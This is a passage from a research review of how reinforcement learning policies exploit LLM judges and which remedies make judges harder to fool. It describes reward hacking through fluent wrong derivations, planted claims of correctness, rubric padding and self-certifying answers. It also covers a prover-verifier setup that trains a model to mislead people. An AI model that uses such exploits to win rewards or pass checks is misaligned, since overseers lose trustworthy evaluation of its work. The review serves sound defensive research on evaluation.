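Seeding the fine-tuning data with these patterns sharply reduces the reinforcement learning needed to produce them. In the six paired runs, the two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples (60 or 76 of 2,000), and exploitation began after 40 to 60 steps, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 graded answers. In the main runs, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and exploitation was most common at 4.0%. Those runs don't show that 1% contamination is enough, because all 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the data. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on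 a different task, however, in which data with about 1% cheating examples made the behaviour return during reinforcement learning.

Exploitation is also easier to learn on hard questions. All the exploitation in these runs happened on questions that the original policy usually got wrong. When a judge rejects most of the answers in a group, the update in favour of an accepted one is large. At these runs' acceptance rates, a wrongly accepted answer counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard questions as on easy ones. Zhou's experiments also suggest that hard questions make exploitation easier, for the simpler reason that a policy that is often wrong gives the judge more errors to accept.

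Exposure also helps to explain why Wang's policies needed so few answers. A policy already writes worked steps for almost every maths question, so it does not have to discover the displayed derivation. In Wang's runs with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, about 49 of the smaller policy's first 64 answers were wrong and the judge accepted about 27% of wrong answers, so about 13 wrong answers were rewarded per step. The exposure of the unseeded patterns, scaled to 64 answers, is below 0.01. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different judges and "a fluent wrong solution" is a much broader pattern than a fixed string. Still, a difference of more than a thousandfold suggests that derivations are the first signal to worry about in ordinary training.

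### Rubrics and padding

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models checked the judges' work but did not affect training.

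Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three frontier models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% at the first check to 65% by the end of the medical run, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The judge's ordinary mistakes could produce a flat rate like that without any learning by the policy. The rising rate under the weak judge is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit that judge.

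The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion. In the second, it implied the required point but never stated it. In the third, it covered the right topic without making the required point. These errors resemble those on maths answers with missing steps, where judges filled the gap themselves.

Better judging did not solve the problem, because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including things, and under 9% went to correctness or to things an answer should avoid. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

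*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) isolated this kind of padding in a task where a program can compute the true score. A model with 4 billion parameters had to cite the features that made a set of access rules allow or block a request. One of the flawed graders checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this grader gave a score of 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In one late example, the model cited eight features when only three mattered.

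A policy can easily cite everything, and it needs no rare behaviour to start from. But the size of the effect varied a lot. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the loss relative to training on the true score was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original.

Training against one LLM judge, a Claude Haiku model, caused no measurable harm. The true score ended at 0.865, compared with 0.871 for training on the exact reward. The judge's task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program checked whether they were the right ones. The result shows that a judge can be a safe source of reward when it does not have to decide what is true, but it comes from a single run.

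### Answers that vouch for themselves

It is less clear whether training also teaches a policy to praise or certify its own answers. Zhou and Wang both describe fluent wrong solutions but mention no claims of checking. Lyu and colleagues' policies did exploit such claims, and in four of the six paired runs a bare claim of correctness was the first pattern they exploited. But the researchers had planted the claims, the judge was a small maths model from 2024, and the claim replaced the answer instead of accompanying it. These runs therefore show that a claim can spread quickly once a policy makes it, but not how often policies come to make it by themselves.

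Rubric training offers some evidence that models learn to produce these signals. Mahmoud and colleagues cite Yun He and colleagues (2025), who observed models writing long evaluations of their own answers that fooled rubric judges, and who then added criteria against this behaviour to the rubrics. Similarly, the policy mentioned earlier went from 1 to 56 self-certifying answers out of 541.

If a policy certifies its own work in 1 answer out of 541 and the judge accepts every such answer, the policy would need about 130,000 to 430,000 graded answers to collect the 234 to 804 rewards seen in Lyu and colleagues' runs. This estimate is rough, because a single occurrence is a very uncertain basis for a rate and those runs used another task. Models that habitually write phrases such as "Let me make sure" in their working would start from a much higher rate wherever the judge can see that working.

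## What makes a judge harder to persuade

The simplest remedies add a sentence or two to the judge's prompt, but most of these make the judge stricter without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones. Remedies that give the judge something the candidate cannot influence, such as a solution the judge worked out itself, a trusted reference or the result of running a program, work much better, but only on tasks where one of these is available.

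### Warnings in the prompt

*Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that tells the judge not to trust an agent's account of its own work, and to rely on the goal, the actions and the screenshots. The table shows the increase in each judge's FPR, in percentage points, caused by invented progress.

| Judge | Rise in FPR, standard prompt | Rise in FPR, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
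| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning removed more than half of the rise for o4-mini and Claude but very little for Pixtral-12B, a small open model. Having the judge list the key points a task requires and check each one had a less consistent effect. Strong warnings also lowered the share of genuine successes that judges accepted by 10 to 20 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such remedies mostly adjust how strict the judge is.

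The value of that trade depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose a warning lowers the FPR by 9 points, as it did for GPT-4o, and the TPR by 15. If 80 of 100 runs are failures, the judge makes about 7 fewer wrong acceptances and 3 more wrong rejections. If only 50 are failures, it makes 4 or 5 fewer wrong acceptances and 7 or 8 more wrong rejections.

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence remedies on ten of their image judges. The table shows mean rejection rates for answers with persuasive explanations, along with d' and c calculated from those means.

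| Sentence added to the prompt | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No explanation shown) | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
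| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The explanations had lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected by about 16 points. The instruction to be conservative, the most effective of the five, recovered 6 of those points. The paper's figure of a 25% improvement is relative to the 24.4% starting point. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from two judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which also rejected about 15 points more of the correct answers. The other eight judges gained 2 points on average. Warning judges that an explanation may mislead them had almost no effect, probably because the warning applies equally to every answer and doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

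Two other experiments with counter-prompts are harder to interpret. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B to ignore attempts at persuasion when it graded flawed maths solutions. The instruction weakened the effect of some persuasive sentences, such as appeals to pity, but not of others, such as those that stress the writer's effort. Without the instruction, however, no sentence raised the judge's average score on these questions by more than 1.8%, or about 0.06 points out of 5. With effects this small, chance could easily determine which sentences a counter-prompt seems to work against.

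Wang and colleagues tested two prompts on the parts of THEATER where judges had done worst, the chemistry questions and the Truthy-DPO preference pairs. One prompt warned against common fallacies and the other asked the judge to reflect on its own reasoning. In chemistry, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points when the misleading text was a short phrase such as "Let me think". With longer fabricated arguments, standard models gained 3 to 9 points and reasoning models 2 to 6. On the preference pairs, self-reflection lowered accuracy by up to 8 points for reasoning models and up to 12 for standard models. Unlike chemistry questions, preference questions often give a judge no facts to return to, so a second look may only replace a reasonable first impression.

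### More checking by the same judge

If warnings mostly change how strict a judge is, a prompt that makes the judge do some checking ought to work better than a warning. Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases for each Python program and use them to assess it. The table shows the effect of the comment "correct code" under the ordinary prompt and this one.

| Prompt | Wrong programs accepted, without → with comment | Correct programs accepted, without → with comment | d', without → with comment |
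|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% → 48.2% | 79.7% → 88.1% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Write test cases | 30.3% → 37.0% | 63.8% → 71.9% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

Prompting the judge to write tests cut the comment's effect on wrong programs from 12 points to 7 but left its effect on correct programs at 8 points. When no comment was present, the judge's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%, mainly because it rejected 16 points more of the correct programs. Moon and colleagues changed only the prompt and do not report running the tests. A judge that has to predict a program's output can make mistakes, and one wrong prediction is enough to make it reject a correct program.

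Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help either. Cai and colleagues had six open-source judges think step by step and then rate each answer, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning reduced the amount by which a plain justification raised the rating of wrong answers, from 0.141 to 0.115, but it also raised the rating of wrong answers shown without any explanation, from 0.555 to 0.619. With the justification, wrong answers were rated 0.73 when the judge reasoned and 0.70 when it did not. A remedy can therefore look successful if it is measured only by the change an explanation causes, even when it makes the judge more lenient overall.

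Reasoning can also make a judge easier to persuade. When Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to explain its grading, the persuasive sentences tended to raise scores further, because the judge worked them into its justification. The original effects were small, which is again a reason for caution. Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite for a small Qwen3 model, whose verdicts became steadier with reasoning switched on, though that model was trained to reason.

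Another way to spend more computation is to ask the same judge many times and take the majority verdict. *Gaming the Judge* reports that invented progress raised GPT-4o's FPR by nearly 93% with 4 votes and about 84% with 32. These must be relative increases, because an FPR that starts near 29% cannot rise by 93 points. GPT-4o therefore accepted about 56% of the failed runs with 4 votes and 53% with 32, an improvement of 3 points for eight times the computation. Voting averages out random variation between verdicts, but it cannot remove a bias that pushes every vote in the same direction.

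Longer thinking helped Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat more. The relative increase in its false positive rate fell from 36% to 22% when its thinking budget rose from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. When the rewriting changed only the style of the agent's thoughts, the benefit levelled off at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and shrank beyond that.

### Anchoring

Anchoring may explain why GPT-4 misgraded maths problems that it could solve by itself. In anchoring, the candidate's answer pulls the judge's own solution or verdict towards it. Even when told to check the answer, an anchored judge can still check it by following the candidate's reasoning.

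Zhou tested this on answers to GSM8K questions that self-play had made more convincing. Qwen3-4B judged the answers in four ways. The last row uses all 1,319 test questions, and the other rows use a sample of 128.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it is shown | 89% |
| Gets an instruction to solve the problem itself first and to reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
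| Writes down its own answer, then compares it with the candidate's | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate, then compares | 1.0% |

Telling the judge to recompute removed 17 of the 89 points. Commit-first judging, which requires the judge to write "My answer:" and a value before any comparison, removed nearly all 89, even though the judge could still see the candidate. The judge's written answer was correct 97% of the time. The result held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose false positive rate was 3.5% when it committed first. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

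Zhou attributes the whole difference to whether the judge solves the problem before or after seeing the candidate answer, but the rule for accepting an answer changed too. Under the recompute prompt, the judge still gave a score, and any score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Under commit-first judging, the candidate's answer had to match the judge's own, so a judge could no longer accept a wrong answer because it seemed reasonable. The token limit may also matter, since the ordinary judge had only 256 tokens to solve the problem and return a formatted score. A cleaner test would give both judges the same token limit and matching rule, and vary only the order.

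### Why an independent answer limits wrong acceptances

Suppose that a judge works out its own answer without any influence from the candidate, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. If the candidate is wrong and the judge accepts it, the judge's own answer must be wrong as well, since it is the same answer. Wrong acceptances therefore cannot be more frequent than the judge's own mistakes:

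FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Solve accuracy here means the share of problems the judge gets right on its own, among those the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so its FPR could be at most 7%. The measured FPR was lower, at 1.0% to 1.2%, because a maths problem has many possible wrong answers and the judge rarely reaches the same one as the candidate.

The formula is useful when the judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate. A judge that reads the candidate before matching answers also accepts a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong, but the candidate may have caused that error. The judge's accuracy when working alone is then a poor guide to its accuracy as a judge.

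Zhou uses the bound to test for anchoring. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers, when an independent solver could accept at most 7%, is not solving independently. Zhou also derives a minimum for the candidate's influence from the difference between these rates, Δ = 0.649. The judge's answer and the candidate's must share at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats of information, or about 1.2 bits. This second step assumes that the judge worked out an answer and then compared the two, as instructed. It may instead have scored the text without solving the problem, in which case it had no answer of its own to be influenced. Either way, instructing a judge to solve the problem does not guarantee that it does so independently.

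The independent verdict also remained reliable as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with rewards based on blind solving, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs and both rounds. In another test, Gemma-3-12B wrote the answers and Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind. The false positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs, and the judge-truth gap stayed at about zero. Earlier training on ordinary verdicts had produced some especially convincing Gemma answers. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% to 64% of the wrong ones when it scored them directly, but 0.5% to 1% when it solved the problems blind.

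The policy did not get better at maths under this reward. A reward that cannot be fooled prevents reward hacking, but it can reinforce correct answers only after the policy finds them.

Blind solving also makes a judge reject correct answers to problems that it fails to solve itself. Qwen3-4B accepted 97% of the correct answers because grade-school maths is easy for it. A judge would reject most of the correct answers to problems that it solves 30% of the time.

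### Whether the judge can solve the task

The bound predicts that committing first should help capable judges and do little for weak ones. Zhou tested this on the coding problems used for best-of-16 selection, where the judge picks from 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. Before judging the candidates, the judge sketched its own algorithm or, in a control, wrote a complete program. The table shows the judge-truth gap, in points, for the selected programs.

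| Judge | Scores the program it is shown | Sketches its own solution first | Writes its own program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Having the judge commit to its own solution first lowered the 8B judge's gap by 15 points but raised the 1.7B judge's by 5. Zhou explains that the small judge's solutions were mostly wrong, so it was comparing candidates against a bad standard. It had also written the candidates, which made them more likely to share the mistakes in its solutions.

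This explanation fits the bound, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Zhou concludes that committing helps every judge that can solve the task, but the table has a before-and-after comparison only for the 8B judge. The harm to the 1.7B judge is also uncertain. On the problems where the length limit did not cut off its own solution, its gap was 56 points, slightly below the 59 it had without committing.

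Exact matching also doesn't protect judges from persuasion when they grade code, because two correct programs can look completely different. The judge has to decide whether the candidate is equivalent to its own solution, and plausible code can sway that decision. This probably explains why a gap of more than 20 points remained even for the 14B judge.

In JUPE, the instruction to determine an answer before judging had a much weaker effect: judges rejected 3 points more of the wrong answers, and d' did not change. The judges' own ability to answer the questions explains some of this. On the main set, the ten judges answered between 38% and 74% of the questions correctly. Each judge's gain from the instruction can be measured as the increase in the share of wrong answers it rejected minus the increase in the share of correct answers it rejected. The six judges that answered at least half of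 the questions correctly gained an average of 2.6 points with persuasive explanations and 4.9 with chains of thought, while the other four lost 1.0 and 4.2. Across all ten judges, accuracy on the questions correlates with the gain at 0.83 for persuasive explanations and 0.60 for chains of thought. These correlations are rough because there are only ten judges, but both are positive, as the bound predicts.

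However, being able to answer the questions is not enough to keep a judge from being persuaded. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the ten judges at answering them, got 74% right. If it had worked out its own answer and accepted only matches, it would have accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers, or somewhat more if those questions were harder than average. With the instruction in place, it accepted 63%. This is probably because the judge never had to write down its own answer. Cai and colleagues added the instruction as one sentence in a prompt that allowed the judge to output only a letter, and they kept every judge's reasoning at the lowest setting.

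Results on JUPE's easy questions point the same way. The judges could answer nearly all of these questions, so if they had solved them independently, they would have accepted at most about 7% of the deliberately wrong answers, far fewer than they accepted after reading persuasive explanations. Cai and colleagues report results for the solve-first instruction only on the harder main set. Testing it on the easy set, once with the single-letter output and once with a written answer before the verdict, would show how much of the protection comes from writing the answer first.

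### Panels and judges from other families

Zhou tested a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B that accepted an answer only when all three judges did. After self-play, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the mildest result. In that run, Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% on its own, so the other two judges added almost no protection.

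A panel works well only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has an FPR of 50%. If the panel accepts an answer only when all three judges do, and their errors were unrelated, it would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. But the judges all respond to how convincing the answer looks, so the panel accepts 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers convincing, the panel's FPR rises to about 66%.

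Zhou proves in general that when several judges respond to a shared signal of plausibility, and each is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the panel's FPR is at least the product of the individual FPRs, and usually higher. Majority voting and averaging have the same problem, because any rule under which more acceptances can only help the candidate also favours more plausible answers. Consistent with this, the measured panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if its members' errors had been independent.

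The panel did worse as a source of reward. After the policy trained against all three judges at once, its wrong answers got past the whole panel 73% of the time, up from 41%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

A single judge from a different model family gave partial protection. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the Qwen policy's answers during training, the gap reached 40 points, compared with 61 on the same questions when the policy judged itself. Some of that difference probably comes from Llama being the strictest of the three judges from the start.

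Panels also do better than a single judge before any policy has been trained against them. On programs written by an untrained policy, a panel of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B accepted 16% of the wrong ones, compared with 26% for Qwen3-8B alone. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted only about 7%. A mixed panel may be worth using for a one-off evaluation. For training, the panel needs at least one member whose rejections do not depend on how the answer looks, such as a blind solver.

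### References, tools and trained judges

A reference answer serves the same purpose as the judge's own solution but does not depend on the judge's ability. It prevented most of GPT-4's wrong acceptances in Zheng and colleagues' small test, but a judge given a reference still reads the candidate's argument. The small judges in *SLMJury* accepted some wrong solutions even when they were given the answer key. When the final answer is a number or a short phrase, a program can extract it and compare it with the reference, so no LLM judge is needed.

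How much a reference helps a judge depends on how good the reference is. If a judge accepts only answers that match the reference and the reference is wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts wrong answers that repeat the mistake. This matters most when a model writes the references, because the policy may make the same mistakes as that model, especially if the two are related. Krumdick and colleagues' comparison of good references with model-written ones fits this.

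For code, running the program settles many questions that reading it cannot. But Brown and colleagues' judges had tools, and a false expert note still overturned many of their correct verdicts. A tool protects the verdict better when its result decides the verdict than when the judge weighs that result against a persuasive claim. Someone then has to supply tests that cover the task, because a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong.

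Developers can also train the judge on misleading answers. Zhou mentions the judge Master-RM, which Zhao and colleagues trained to resist the empty openers that had fooled earlier models. That kind of training uses fixed strings, whereas self-play produces ordinary wrong solutions that change as the policy learns.

One way to make a judge harder to persuade is to train it together with its opponent, as in prover-verifier games. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns reward when the verifier accepts its solution, which must be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and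 the cycle repeats.

Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training that makes the verifier harder to fool also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The helpful prover ended up less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. The main limitation is that the method needs problems with known answers, so on other tasks it depends on the verifier's skill carrying over. *Gaming the Judge* recommends training judges on manipulated reasoning as a next step but tests only remedies that need no training.

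Another approach is to have a second model argue against the answer during judging, which may draw the judge's attention to an error it would have missed. Zhou cites an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which weak judges did better with a debate between two stronger models than with one stronger model arguing alone. A judge reading a single answer with its derivation is in a position like the second, where judges did worse.

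### Hiding the derivation

The most direct remedy is to remove the persuasive text. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, hiding DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning would have prevented most of GPT-4o's wrong acceptances.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge would also remove evidence that some judges use well. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the agents' unaltered thoughts from the records, most judges recognised fewer of the genuine successes, and o4-mini's rate fell by 13 points. A click on a web page can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Zhu and colleagues' small judges also benefited from justifications on maths answers, but far more when they had to reply immediately than when they could reason first. Hiding the derivation therefore does much less harm to a judge that can reason before it answers.

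How much to hide depends on the task:

- When the final answer is short and the judge can solve the problem, it needs neither the derivation nor the candidate until it has committed to an answer.
- When an agent has acted in an environment, developers can keep the actions and their results and hide the agent's commentary. Advani's judges separated false claims of success from real successes slightly better without the agent's last message, though still poorly.
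- When the answer is a proof, the derivation is what the judge has to grade, so hiding it is impossible. A reference proof and a marking scheme then have to take the place of a matching answer, and the olympiad results show that judges with both still overgrade.

The hardest case is a question that the judge cannot solve and that has no reference answer. If the judge sees only the answer, it has to guess, but seeing the derivation may either help it find a real error or mislead it with a coherent but wrong argument. One possible compromise is to ask for a verdict before and after the judge sees the derivation, and to send the answers on which the two differ to a stronger judge or a person. GPT-4o reversed a correct rejection on most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, so this procedure would have flagged them, but it would also have flagged every correct answer that the judge accepted only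 after seeing the reasoning. None of the experiments on remedies measured how many answers a person would then have to read.
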